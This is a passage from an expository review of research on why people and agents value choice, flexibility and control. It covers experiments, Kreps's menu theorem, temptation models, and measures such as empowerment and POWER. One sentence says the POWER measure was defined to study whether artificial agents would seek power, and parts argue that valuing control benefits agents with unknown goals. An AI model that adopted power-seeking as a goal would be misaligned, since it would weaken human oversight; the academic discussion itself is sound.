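These comparisons don't prove that choice has intrinsic value. In the model, b represents any value "free" has beyond its rewards, and fitting b doesn't show where that value comes from. People might like choosing or having control, or they might just be following a habit from everyday life.

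### Choice or control

In a third experiment, Munuera and colleagues reduced people's control without taking away their choice. The 36 people from the second experiment had done this one first. Every picture paid 75% of the time. On some trials, the computer replaced the participant's chosen picture with the other one. The swap rate was 0%, 15% or 30%, depending on the block, and was the same for free and forced trials. The computer also varied which picture it marked on forced trials, so they offered at least as much variety as free trials.

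Without swaps, participants picked "free" 69% of the time. This was almost the same as in the comparable block of the second experiment, where the forced picture never varied, so a wish for variety does not explain the preference. The rate fell by 2.4 percentage points with swaps on 15% of trials and by 5.4 with swaps on 30%, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.298).

The loss of control was much larger. With no swaps, selecting a picture raises its chance of appearing from 0 to 1, a ΔP of 1. With swaps on 30% of trials, selecting it raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.7, a ΔP of 0.4. If the preference above 50% had been proportional to ΔP, it would have fallen from 19 points to about 8, and people would have picked "free" 58% of the time. They picked it about 64% of the time. This suggests that people like to choose even when their choices are unreliable, but the estimate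 is too imprecise to rule out a fall to 58%.

The swaps had clearer effects on how people responded from one trial to the next. In blocks with more swaps, participants were less likely to switch to "free" after a forced trial, but just as likely to pick "free" again after a free trial. When their selected picture had appeared, they were more likely to select it again if it had led to a reward, but when the computer had swapped it, they tended to repeat their selection whether or not they had received a reward.

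Munuera and colleagues interpret this repetition as an attempt to keep control when something threatens it. They also mention a simpler explanation, that people learn from the results of their own selections and ignore results that follow a swap. This would produce the same behaviour without any wish for control.

All the pictures were equally likely to pay, so participants could never influence their chance of a reward. The swaps only reduced their control over which picture appeared, which they had little reason to care about. A preference for controlling rewards might therefore respond more strongly to swaps than it could in this experiment. Still, participants picked "free" about two-thirds of the time, even though their choices didn't affect their earnings. Liljeholm's students, by contrast, showed no significant preference for playing for themselves when both machines had identical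 odds. Munuera's free pictures looked different from each other, which may have been enough to make choosing between them feel worthwhile.

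## Preference for flexibility under uncertain future tastes

People can want options even if they place no value on the act of choosing. Suppose a diner books a restaurant today and orders tomorrow. One restaurant serves only fish, another only steak, and a third serves both. A diner who doesn't know what they will feel like eating has a good reason to book the third. Economists use the word "menu" for a set of options from which someone will choose later, and they study how people rank menus before choosing from them.

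If the diner already knows tomorrow's taste, only the best item on each menu matters. Someone who is sure to want steak will order it at either restaurant that serves it, so the fish adds nothing. If u(x) is the worth of item x, then:

value of menu A = the highest u(x) among the items in A

If a menu is worth only as much as its best item, a combined menu can't be worth more than both of the smaller menus, because its best item also appears on one of them. A diner who strictly prefers the combined menu to each of the smaller ones must therefore be judging menus in some other way. Tjalling Koopmans discussed this kind of flexibility in 1964. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked out exactly which rankings of menus can be explained by uncertainty about future tastes.

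### Kreps's theorem

Kreps considers someone who can rank all the menus that a finite list of items allows. A ≿ B means that menu A is at least as good as menu B, A ≻ B that it is strictly better, and A ~ B that the person is indifferent. A ∪ B is the menu containing every item from either. The ranking has to satisfy two axioms:

1. If A contains everything in B, then A ≿ B.
2. If A ~ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ~ A ∪ B ∪ C for every menu C.

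Under the first axiom, extra options never make a menu worse. Under the second, if adding B to a menu brings no benefit, adding it still brings none after the menu has grown. For example, a diner who doesn't care whether a steakhouse adds fish shouldn't start to care once it has added salad. Someone who sees no benefit in having two dishes instead of one, but likes having three, would break this axiom.

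Kreps proved that a ranking satisfies both axioms if and only if there is a finite set of possible future tastes, s, and a worth U(x, s) for each item under each taste, such that this sum puts the menus in the same order:

V(A) = Σ over s of [the highest U(x, s) among the items in A]

The person acts as if they expect to learn their taste and then pick the best item for it. The formula needs no separate probabilities, because halving the utilities for a taste has the same effect as halving its probability.

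We can check this with two possible tastes:

| Tomorrow's taste | Fish only | Steak only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards fish | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Leaning towards steak | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Total, V | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The menu with both dishes is best, as the first axiom allows. To check the second axiom, suppose the fish restaurant adds soup, which is worth 0 under both tastes. The restaurant's total stays at 4. If it also adds steak, the total is 7 with or without the soup.

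Every sum of this kind satisfies the axioms. Adding items to a menu can't lower the value of its best item under any taste, so it can't lower the sum. If adding B to A leaves the sum unchanged, then B never improves on the best item in A, so adding B to a menu that contains both A and C leaves the sum unchanged too.

The harder half of the proof is constructing the tastes from the ranking alone. One way is to first fill each menu by adding every item that, on its own, would not change the menu's rank. By the second axiom, adding all these items together doesn't change its rank either. For each full menu, we then define a taste under which everything on that menu is worth −w and everything else is worth 0. A diner with this taste gets −w if everything the restaurant serves is on the full menu, and 0 otherwise. The total for any menu A is therefore minus the sum of the weights, w, of all the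 full menus that contain A.

By the first axiom, those full menus are all at least as good as A. If worse full menus have much larger weights, the totals are in the right order, and we can adjust the weights so that equally good menus tie. In the restaurant example, a weight of 2 for the fish menu and 1 for the steak menu gives totals of −2 for fish, −1 for steak and 0 for both. Nehring (1999) gives a simple proof of the theorem using a related technique called conjugate Möbius inversion.

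### Menus of lotteries

The constructed tastes differ from those in the table but produce the same ranking, so we can't infer from the ranking which tastes the diner has in mind. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, largely solved this problem by letting menus include lotteries, such as an equal chance of steak or salad.

Suppose a diner always likes steak best and salad least but doesn't know how much they will like fish. Steak is worth 1, salad is worth 0, and fish is equally likely to be worth 0.8 or 0.2. If menus contain only these dishes, the diner looks certain of their taste, because they always rank the dishes in the same order. But a lottery with an equal chance of steak or salad is worth 0.5, which is sometimes better than fish and sometimes worse. Fish alone and the lottery alone are each worth 0.5 on average,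 while a menu with both is worth (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65 because the diner can choose after learning how much they like fish, so a preference for that menu reveals their uncertainty.

When menus contain lotteries, the set of future tastes is essentially unique, and its size measures how uncertain the person is. Dekel and colleagues also allow for people who prefer fewer options. In a later correction, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) showed that two of the original results needed stronger axioms.

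Liljeholm's rooms of gambling options are menus of lotteries too, and the planning model values them by the same calculation.

Menu choices still can't separate how likely a taste is from how much it matters. Adding fish to a steak-only menu raises the menu's expected value by 1 unit whether fish has a 50% chance of being better than steak by 2 units or a 10% chance of being better by 10.

### Counting options

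In these models, an option has value only because the person might use it. Amartya Sen and others have argued that the freedom to choose can matter in itself, apart from the worth of what someone ends up choosing. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to rank menus by freedom alone, and proposed three axioms:

1. Two menus with one item each offer equal freedom: {x} ~ {y}.
2. Two items offer more freedom than one: {x, y} ≻ {x}.
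3. Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which offers more freedom: A ≿ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≿ B ∪ {x}.

Together, the axioms imply that the menu with more items always offers more freedom, even though each axiom looks reasonable by itself. For example, the first axiom makes fish alone and salad alone equal. The third allows us to add steak to each, so {fish, steak} ~ {salad, steak}. Steak alone and cake alone are also equal, and adding salad to each gives {salad, steak} ~ {salad, cake}. So {fish, steak} ~ {salad, cake}, and the same method works for any two menus of equal length. The second axiom ranks {fish, steak} above {fish}, and adding salad to both ranks {fish, steak, salad} above {fish, salad}. Since menus of equal length are equal, any menu of three ranks above any menu of two.

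Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle". It ranks three rotten apples above two fresh ones, and two nearly identical red wines equal to a red and a white. Empowerment has the same weakness, since it ranks menus the same way as counting when every choice has a certain and distinct result.

Sen objected to the first axiom with the example of someone going home from the office. In one case they may only walk normally, and in the other they may only hop on one leg. The axiom implies that they are equally free in both cases, which Sen thought absurd for someone who wants to walk.

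Counting only options that a reasonable person might want doesn't solve the problem, because it conflicts with the first axiom, as Peter Jones and Robert Sugden showed in 1982. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Allowing the hopper to walk increases their freedom, so {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}. Allowing the walker to hop adds nothing, so {walk, hop} ~ {walk}. Then {walk} must offer more freedom than {hop}, but the first axiom makes them equal. A consistent ranking requires giving up one of these principles, and dropping the first axiom means letting the quality of options affect how much freedom they provide.

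Kreps's model can reproduce the ranking of menus by number of options, even though that ranking belongs to a theory that values freedom for its own sake. Suppose there are ten dishes and a diner expects one of ten equally likely cravings, each of which makes a different dish worth 1 and all the others worth 0. A menu of four dishes satisfies four of the cravings, so its value summed over all ten cravings is 4. The total for any other menu is likewise the number of dishes on it.

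Flexibility in Kreps's model is wholly instrumental, because this diner cares only about what they will eat. But they rank menus exactly as someone would who valued having options and didn't care what the options were, so an observer who sees only the bookings will see a preference for having options for its own sake.

### From the menu to the order

The observer could learn more by following the diner to the restaurant. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, set out how bookings and orders should fit together if people predict their own tastes correctly. They give two conditions:

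1. If adding an item makes a menu strictly better, the person must sometimes choose that item from the larger menu.
2. If the person sometimes chooses an added item, then adding it must make the menu strictly better, unless they chose it only to break a tie.

Someone who breaks the first condition pays to have fish available but never orders it, which Ahn and Sarver suggest would indicate "a pure preference for freedom of choice". Someone who breaks the second orders fish on some evenings but wouldn't have paid to have it on the menu, which suggests that they didn't foresee that they would sometimes want it.

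Orders also help separate the likelihood of a taste from its importance. If the diner prefers fish on 10% of evenings, the taste for fish has a probability of 10%, and the value they place on having fish available shows how much it matters on those evenings.

An observer cannot easily establish that someone never uses an option. A diner who has a 3% chance of wanting fish each evening has about a 5% chance of going 100 evenings without ordering it. The rarer the need, the longer the observer has to wait, and people have good reason to keep some options for rare emergencies.

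In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Dean and McNeill (2014) tested the theory with online workers who solved sums for money. A "low" contract paid $0.20 for 20 sums, a "high" contract paid $0.40 for 50, and a "flexible" contract let workers aim for either target. Participants first worked under each contract once. They then chose between pairs of contracts, with small payments attached to one or the other, and worked under one of their chosen contracts.

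Dean and McNeill excluded the 48% of participants who gave careless answers, which left 124 people. Of these, 35% gave up money to have the flexible contract instead of either of the others. Another 32% valued one target but not adding the other, and 19% were indifferent. Only 6% preferred a contract with fewer options, and the remaining 9% gave inconsistent rankings. When Dean and McNeill also counted people who wanted flexibility only with a smaller low target, the share who wanted it rose from 35% to 48%.

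Participants mostly paid for options that people like them used:

| Option added by the flexible contract | Used by those who paid for it | Used by those who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 20 sums for $0.20 | 37% | 9% |
| 50 sums for $0.40 | 77% | 42% |

The second condition also held fairly well. Excluding people who were indifferent between all the contracts, 96% of those who stopped at the low target and 83% of those who reached the high one had paid to have that target available.

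These figures can't rule out a pure taste for options. Each person worked under the flexible contract only once before choosing, so Dean and McNeill had to pool participants to estimate how often they used each target. Of the 43 participants who paid for flexibility, 28 went for the high target, 12 for the low one and 3 for neither. Changing moods could produce this pattern, but so could a group in which most people always solve 50 sums, others always solve 20, and all like having both targets available.

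A second experiment tested the role of uncertainty more directly. The high target was equally likely to be 30 or 70 sums, and participants learned which only after choosing a contract. Of the 61 people who passed the checks, 41% wanted flexibility. When they knew the target in advance, 23% wanted it for 30 sums and 16% for 70. A taste for options as such would not change with uncertainty, so it can't explain why demand was higher when the target was unknown. It could still explain some of the demand that remained when the target was known.

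### When choices are random for other reasons

Ahn and Sarver's conditions treat variation in a person's choices as a sign of changing tastes or tie-breaking. Recent experiments raise doubts about this. Adeney (2026) studied why people often choose a mixture of two lotteries over either one alone. People might like mixtures, have firm preferences but choose with some error, or be unsure what they prefer. Fewer than 15% of observations fitted a liking for mixtures, while about 75% fitted stochastic choice, in which the same person chooses differently from the same options on different occasions.

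Errors in choice would make the first of Ahn and Sarver's conditions much less useful. Suppose a diner likes long menus for their own sake, always wants steak, and occasionally orders the wrong dish. Over enough evenings they will order everything on the menu, so they will pass the test for valuing flexibility only instrumentally.

People may also randomize their choices deliberately. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) repeatedly offered participants the same pairs of lotteries. The participants' choices kept varying, and the difficulty of the task didn't explain why. They varied their choices more systematically when prominent features of the lotteries conflicted, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes. The experiments used lotteries rather than menus, but they suggest that researchers need to know why someone sometimes orders fish before concluding that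 the person's taste has changed.

### Keeping doors open

People sometimes give up more to keep options open than the options seem to be worth. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) had 157 people play a computer game with three doors leading to three rooms. Players had 100 clicks. Each click inside a room paid 3 cents on average, and moving to another room used a click and paid nothing. For about half of the players, all the doors stayed open. For the others, a door shrank every time they clicked elsewhere and vanished permanently after 15 such clicks, unless they clicked on it to restore it.

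Players switched rooms 7.47 times on average when the doors were permanent and 16.70 times when they could vanish. Since every room paid the same on average, the best strategy was to pick one and stay there. Compared with that strategy, players lost 8% of their earnings with permanent doors and 14% with vanishing ones.

In this experiment, players had to discover what the rooms paid, so they had some reason to keep all three available. Shin and Ariely therefore ran a second experiment with 105 people, in which some players practised first and others learned in advance that the rooms had the same average payoff. Players with this information switched less often, but the threat of losing a door still made them switch more, and this effect did not differ significantly in size between the groups. The players who knew the averages didn't know which room had the widest range of payoffs, so a few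 visits might still have made sense for someone who cared about risk. According to a press account on Dan Ariely's website, players kept rushing back to save doors even when each switch also cost them cash.

Shin and Ariely interpret this as an aversion to loss rather than a desire for flexibility. In their last experiment, players could bring back a vanished door, so letting one vanish didn't reduce their flexibility, but they still tried to keep doors from disappearing. Shin and Ariely call this initial evidence for their interpretation. If they are right, someone might pay to stop a restaurant from taking fish off its menu but pay nothing to have it added. Kreps's model cannot represent this difference, because it values a menu only by what is on it.

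### When fewer options are better

Kreps's first axiom fails for people who want to avoid temptation. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a model of such people in 2001. Each item has a worth, u, which reflects what the person wants to choose when they think ahead, and a temptation, v, which they feel when the item is in front of them:

value of a menu = highest (u + v) on the menu − highest v on the menu

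Suppose salad has a worth of 5 and a temptation of 0, while cake has a worth of 2 and a temptation of 2. A menu with only salad is then worth 5, and a menu with only cake is worth (2 + 2) − 2 = 2. If a restaurant serves both, the diner orders salad, because its worth plus temptation is 5 and the cake's is 4, but the menu is worth only 5 − 2 = 3. The diner eats the same meal as at a restaurant that serves only salad, but the menu is worth 2 less because they have to resist the cake. They would therefore pay to have the cake removed from the menu, even though they would not order it.

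Few of Dean and McNeill's participants wanted such a restriction, although Dean and McNeill cite an experiment in which data-entry workers in India did. They suggest that many people want both commitment and flexibility, and that uncertainty about future tastes may offset the wish for commitment. Someone who wants to make themselves work hard tomorrow may still avoid a contract that pays only for the higher target, because they fear being too tired to meet it.

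Le Lec and Tarroux (2020), in *On Attitudes to Choice*, found a more general dislike of choosing. People valued a menu less than its best item, and adding a worse item lowered its value further. The earlier working paper, *On attitude towards choice*, explains that a menu's value was measured as the smallest amount of money people would accept in place of it. People who are sure of their tastes should value a menu as much as its best item, and people who are unsure should value it at least as much, so neither certainty nor uncertainty about tastes explains the results.

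Longer menus can also make people worse off by overwhelming them, an effect called choice overload. The evidence on how common it is has been inconclusive. In *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022) argue that the usual tests are too weak to detect it. They use more powerful tests and report strong evidence of overload in new experimental data.

Average results can hide opposite attitudes to choice. In one experiment, people could take a preselected lottery or choose between two others. Their estimated average willingness to pay for the extra choice was negative, but about 41% of them placed a positive value on it. Munuera's participants, by contrast, mostly preferred to choose, perhaps because they had only a few familiar pictures to choose between.

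The price someone puts on a menu reflects both how much they value having options and how much they dislike choosing. If a diner values the extra options on a longer menu at 10 pence but would pay 15 pence to avoid having to choose among them, they will pay 5 pence to avoid that menu. Choice aversion is therefore compatible with valuing options intrinsically, and an experimenter who wants to detect that value has to make choosing as easy as possible.

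## The argument that valuing control prepares an agent for unknown goals

A diner who books a restaurant before knowing tomorrow's taste has good reason to want a long menu. Similar reasoning might explain why people want control in general:

1. Agents have to act before they know their later goals.
2. Control raises what they can attain, averaged over the goals they might turn out to have.
3. That average is costly to work out, but a simple measure of control tracks it.
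4. An agent that values control directly therefore does better than one that doesn't.

If the argument works, a taste for control is an efficient rule of thumb that evolution or experience could have given people.

Agents often don't know their later goals. Appetites change, and people choose what to study years before they choose a job. The unknown goals may also be someone else's. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), an assistant program without information about what a person wants acts to increase that person's influence over what happens next. But people almost always know something about their later goals. Someone who has just had lunch may not know what they will want for dinner, but they know it will be food.

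### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined a measure of what an agent can attain, averaged over goals, and called it POWER. They wanted to study whether artificial agents would seek power, but the definition applies to any agent. A goal here is a reward function, which gives every state a number. For a state s:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [best attainable value from s − reward in s]

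The best attainable value is what the agent gets by following the best policy for that goal. The formula subtracts the reward in s because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front rescales the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

We can apply this to the four rooms by supposing that an agent enters a room and only then learns whether it wants food or water. Both wishes are equally likely, and the right item is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If only the next press counts (γ close to 0), POWER is the agent's chance of getting what it wants, averaged over the two wishes:

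| Room | Chance if it wants food | Chance if it wants water | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Shuffled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Same | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Noisy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 bits |

The Sorted room scores highest on both measures, but the Noisy room comes closer to it on POWER than on empowerment. The Noisy room has 60% of the Sorted room's advantage in POWER (0.3 out of 0.5) but only 28% of its empowerment.

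*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) objects that POWER does not distinguish control from luck, since a state that gives an agent high rewards regardless of its actions has high POWER. For example, if either button in a fifth room delivered both food and water, that room would have a POWER of 1, like the Sorted room, although it offers no control. So an agent can be prepared for an unknown goal either by having control or by having plenty regardless of its actions. An agent that gave up plenty to gain control could end up less prepared.

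The same paper objects that POWER depends on an assumption about which goals are likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a dead end has the highest POWER if being there is the agent's only possible goal. In the four rooms, an agent that will want food 90% of the time has a POWER of 0.9 in the Same room and 0.8 in the Noisy room, so it should prefer the Same room, where it has no control.

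POWER also assumes that the agent knows what its actions do, but control prepares an agent for unknown goals only if the agent learns how to use it. A newcomer to the Sorted room who doesn't know which button brings food will get the right item only half the time. To allow for this, Turner and colleagues propose a version of POWER that replaces the best policy with the best one the agent knows. Their example has five possible final states, two of which an agent could reach only by finding a single correct action among an astronomical number. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, an agent acting at random gets 0.5 on average, one that knows how to reach the three easy states gets 0.75, and one that knows how to reach all five gets 0.83.

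### A simpler measure

Calculating POWER exactly means finding the best policy for every possible goal, which is rarely practical. Empowerment doesn't require a list of goals, but it is also slow to compute. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) offers a faster way to approximate it.

Empowerment can also rank rooms in the wrong order. Suppose an agent is equally likely to want food, water or a blanket. One room has a button that always delivers food and another that always delivers water. A second room has a button for each of the three items, which delivers that item 70% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time. The first room has more empowerment (1 bit, compared with 0.40), but the agent is slightly more likely to get what it wants in the second (70%, compared with 67%).

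Another weakness is that empowerment depends only on where the agent can end up. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram, which we can translate into meals. One restaurant offers either soup followed by steak or salad followed by fish, while another lets diners combine either starter with either main course. Both restaurants give a diner two possible dishes at each course, so empowerment is 1 bit per course in both. But someone who turns out to want soup and fish can order that meal only at the second restaurant.

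Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025), in *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, looked for a measure that fits unknown goals better. They define the sense of control as a person's readiness to collect rewards that nobody has announced yet. In their model, an agent knows how its actions work and settles in a state. It then learns which state is its goal, and has one step to get there. Where it should settle depends on its aim:

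| Aim | What the agent should count |
|---|---|
| Get the highest expected reward | distinct actions |
| Be most likely to have an action that is certain to reach the goal | states it can reach with certainty |
| Be most likely to have an action that might reach the goal | states it could possibly reach |

According to Modirshanechi and colleagues, each earlier measure of control captures only one of these counts, and different measures capture different ones. Their own measure, degree-ℓ empowerment, covers all three. It takes the agent's best chance of reaching each possible next state, adjusts that chance to favour either certainty or possibility, and combines the results. A simple formula with these properties is:

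degree-ℓ empowerment = average over possible outcomes of (best chance of that outcome)^ℓ

When ℓ is 1, the exponent changes nothing, and the scores for the four rooms are the same as their POWER. Other values of ℓ change the ranking:

| Room | ℓ near 0 | ℓ = 0.5 | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 2 | ℓ very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shuffled | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Same | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
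| Noisy | 1 | 0.89 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 |

The Same room always satisfies one wish and never the other, whereas the Shuffled room might satisfy either. Someone with an ℓ below 1 prefers the Shuffled room because it leaves both possibilities open. Someone with an ℓ above 1 prefers the Same room, and someone with an ℓ of 1 is indifferent.

Multiplying the scores by the number of outcomes, two, shows why an ℓ of 1 amounts to counting distinct actions. The Sorted room then scores 2. The Shuffled and Same rooms score 1 because, in each, both buttons do the same thing and so count as one action. The Noisy room scores 1.6 because its buttons are only partly distinct.

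This supports the claim that a simple measure can track readiness for goals that are one step away and equally likely. An agent needs to know only its best chance of each outcome. But the measure doesn't always reflect controllability. When ℓ is near 0, the Shuffled room scores as highly as the Sorted room, even though nothing in it depends on the agent's choice.

### Choosing a room before the coin appears

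Modirshanechi and colleagues tested their measure on 71 people with a game about collecting gold. A coin appears at random in one of the outer squares of a 3×3 room, and the player gets it if an action takes them to that square. Some actions always lead to the same square, while others lead to one of several. On each of 132 trials, participants chose which of two rooms they preferred before knowing where the coin would be. They knew the experimenter would pick the best action for them, so they had no reason to choose a room for the pleasure of acting in it.

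For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be in any of eight squares. In one room, the player has two actions, each of which always leads to the same square. They can reach two squares with certainty, so they get the coin 2/8 = 25% of the time. In another room, each of the two actions leads to one of two squares with equal probability. The player can try for any of four squares but reaches the one they want only half the time, so they get the coin 4/8 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. Someone who cares only about the number of coins should be indifferent between the rooms. But the second room scores higher than the first with an ℓ of 0.5 (0.35, compared with 0.25) and lower with an ℓ of 2 (0.125, compared with 0.25).

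Degree-ℓ empowerment best explained the choices of 50 participants. A simple count of actions best explained those of another 17, and the remaining four were best described by a model with a separate value for every room. About two thirds of the 50 favoured possibility and one third certainty. Participants who reported a more internal locus of control tended to favour possibility, although Modirshanechi and colleagues say this link needs more data.

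None of the 50 had an ℓ of 1, the degree that earns the most coins. In a pair of rooms like the one above, this makes no difference to earnings. In other pairs, someone with a low ℓ would accept a smaller chance of getting the coin to have more squares within reach. People's sense of control therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to readiness, but not the most efficient one. The 17 who counted actions would do about as well as possible whenever no two actions led to the same square.

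A later preprint, *An integrative framework for the human sense of control*, reports that the measure predicted people's preferences in two experiments where they prepared to seek rewards or avoid punishments. Avoiding something may require less control than obtaining it. With two buttons that each lead to a different, certain outcome, a person can avoid any single bad outcome, no matter how many outcomes are possible.

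These experiments suggest that people can judge how well a situation prepares them for a goal they don't yet know. They don't show that people value this readiness for its own sake, because participants in the coin game were preparing to collect coins.

### Why not just plan?

An agent that plans for changes in its tastes, as in Liljeholm's model, will choose the Sorted room even if it doesn't value control. Valuing control directly is useful only if planning takes a lot of computation or the agent plans badly.

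Suppose an agent currently wants food. It can have the Same room for free or pay 0.1 for the Sorted room, and it will use the room later, when it may want water instead. Planning for later wishes takes effort worth 0.02. The table shows what three kinds of agent can expect to gain:

| Chance of wanting food later | Considers only its current wish | Always pays for control | Plans for later wishes |
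|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.93 |

In the first two rows, the agent that always gives up reward for control does best, because it makes the same choice as the planner without the effort of planning. In the last row it does worst, because it gives up reward for control that it rarely needs. Whether a built-in preference for control helps an agent therefore depends on how predictable its goals tend to be.

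### The optimal reward problem

In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked a more general version of this question: what should evolution make rewarding? They had set out the idea earlier in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. Evolution judges an animal by its fitness, such as its number of offspring, but the animal learns from rewards like the taste of food. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward function that leads to the highest fitness:

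best reward function = the one that gives the highest average fitness when an agent learns from it over a lifetime, across many environments

One candidate reward function rewards the agent only for fitness. Because the search includes this function, the best one can't do worse, and it may do better.

Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions on a simulated agent that lived on a grid with two boxes. The boxes were in corners that varied between lifetimes. To eat, the agent had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before the food escaped. Fitness was the number of meals. In one condition, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life and held food for the next 10,000.

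The best reward function in that condition rewarded the agent for eating and also encouraged it to open boxes. The agent lost 0.05 on most hungry steps, but only 0.01 when one box was half open. It therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, and knew how to reach and open them by the time food appeared. This fits the argument well, because the agent practised a form of control before it was useful. But it was rewarded specifically for opening boxes, not for control in general.

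In a second simulation, a bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. It could see a worm only from the same square, and each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. Over 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating caught about one worm on average, while a bird that moved at random caught about 61. With the best reward function, which mostly rewarded actions the bird hadn't taken recently, it caught about 409.

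The bird rewarded only for eating did so badly because it assumed that its current observations told it everything relevant, so it got stuck expecting food where it had found food before. The extra reward made up for this flaw. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who similarly concluded that an agent that fully understood the world would do best by caring only about its number of descendants, but that one with a limited understanding can benefit from caring about intermediate steps.

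This supports the general idea that an imperfect agent can do better by valuing something other than its final goal. But neither simulation included a measure such as empowerment among the possible rewards. A direct test would let the search give control any weight from zero upwards, while varying how often goals change and how well the agent can plan. If the argument is right, the best weight should be highest for poor planners whose goals change often, and close to zero for good planners.

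### Motivation learned across lifetimes

In *Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?*, Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues (2024) let a motivation develop instead of choosing it from a list. In each lifetime, their simulated agent made 100 plays across ten slot machines. Each machine's average payout was set at random at the start of the lifetime and then stayed fixed.

The agent combined two learners. One started from scratch each lifetime and tracked the rewards from the machines. The other was a neural network that improved over 500,000 lifetimes, much as an instinct might evolve. During a lifetime, the network received information about which machines the agent had played but not about the rewards, so Sandbrink and colleagues call its influence intrinsic motivation. The two learners had equal influence on every choice.

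The combined agent earned 87.7 on average, compared with 72.9 for an agent that favoured machines it had tried less often and 59.9 for one that acted at random half the time. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the reported error on the first figure (±25.9) is too large to be consistent with the reported significance tests. The comparison also put the hand-made rules at a disadvantage, because their influence stayed equally strong throughout and kept the agents exploring after exploration had stopped being useful.

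The learned motivation led the agent to try different machines early on and then to choose one of them habitually. This behavior is exploration, and the agent could not have learned to value control in this task, because all ten machines were always available and no choice affected what it could do later.

In another version, the first machine was the best in every lifetime. The network then favoured that machine from the first play, and the agent earned 999.9, compared with 908.2 and 532.7 for the hand-made rules. When the best option never changes, an agent gains more from a built-in preference for that option than from a general interest in its options.

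The results were mixed when payouts changed during a lifetime. In this version, the network could also see the rewards:

| Chance of new payouts after each play | Learned motivation | Favours less-tried machines | Random half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.0 | 43.0 | 20.0 |
| 20% | 32.0 | 33.0 | 18.0 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 7.8 | 17.0 |

The learned motivation did best when payouts changed fairly slowly, but acting at random earned more than it did when payouts changed after half of all plays. Payouts that change this often leave little to learn, so even an agent with unpredictable goals may gain little from preparing for those goals.

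### When valuing control goes wrong

Options can cost more than they are worth. Suppose each button in a room reliably delivers a different item, whose value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the agent learns the values before choosing which button to press, it can expect n/(n + 1) from n buttons, which is 0.5 for one button, 0.67 for two, 0.75 for three, 0.8 for four and 0.83 for five. If each button costs 0.04, the fourth is worth buying because it adds 0.05, but the fifth adds only 0.03. Empowerment (log₂ n) has no upper limit, although the expected value can never exceed 1. An agent that valued each bit of empowerment at 0.2 would buy seven buttons. Some participants in a study by Solomyak and colleagues made a similar mistake by buying extra tickets when one was enough.

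An agent can also look the wrong distance ahead. Turner and colleagues point out that the horizon in empowerment is arbitrary and can affect the result. For example, suppose a traveller has to move every day between a town and three villages, which connect only to the town. Starting from the town, the traveller could be in any of the villages after an odd number of days (an empowerment of 1.58 bits), but only in the town after an even number (0 bits). To judge how much control the town offers, the traveller would need to know on which day their goal will become clear. POWER avoids a cut-off by discounting later rewards gradually, but it still requires a discount factor.

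Once an agent knows its goal, keeping options open may make its route less direct. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the route to the lower-POWER state is best for two thirds of goals. This is possible because POWER is an average across goals, so a large advantage for a few can outweigh a small disadvantage for many.

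An agent preparing for an unknown goal must also be able to respond when it finds out what the goal is. SensorimotorAI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026) summarises a proof that no agent can maximise both its empowerment and its plasticity (roughly, how far its observations can shape its actions). An agent could still have plenty of each.

Finally, an agent that values options may hoard them instead of using them. Some reward functions in the box simulation made the agent keep both boxes open more often than the best function did, but the agent then didn't take the time to eat. Shin and Ariely's players likewise used clicks to save doors when they could have been earning money. A traveller who got 0.3 a day from the pleasure of standing at a crossroads and only 0.2 a day from reaching any destination would never leave. To avoid this, an agent should value control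 less as its goal becomes clearer, much as Sandbrink's agent explored at first and then settled on a machine.

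## Intrinsic value and cached instrumental value

If a taste for control helps people who don't yet know their goals, they could have acquired it through reasoning, experience or evolution. Their behaviour might look the same in each case. Suppose a woman has to open one of two boxes, and can earn £3 by letting a computer pick the box for her. The computer picks as well as she does, but she turns down the money and picks for herself. There are at least four explanations:

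- Planned benefit: she expects picking to bring her something worth more than £3, such as information that she can use later.
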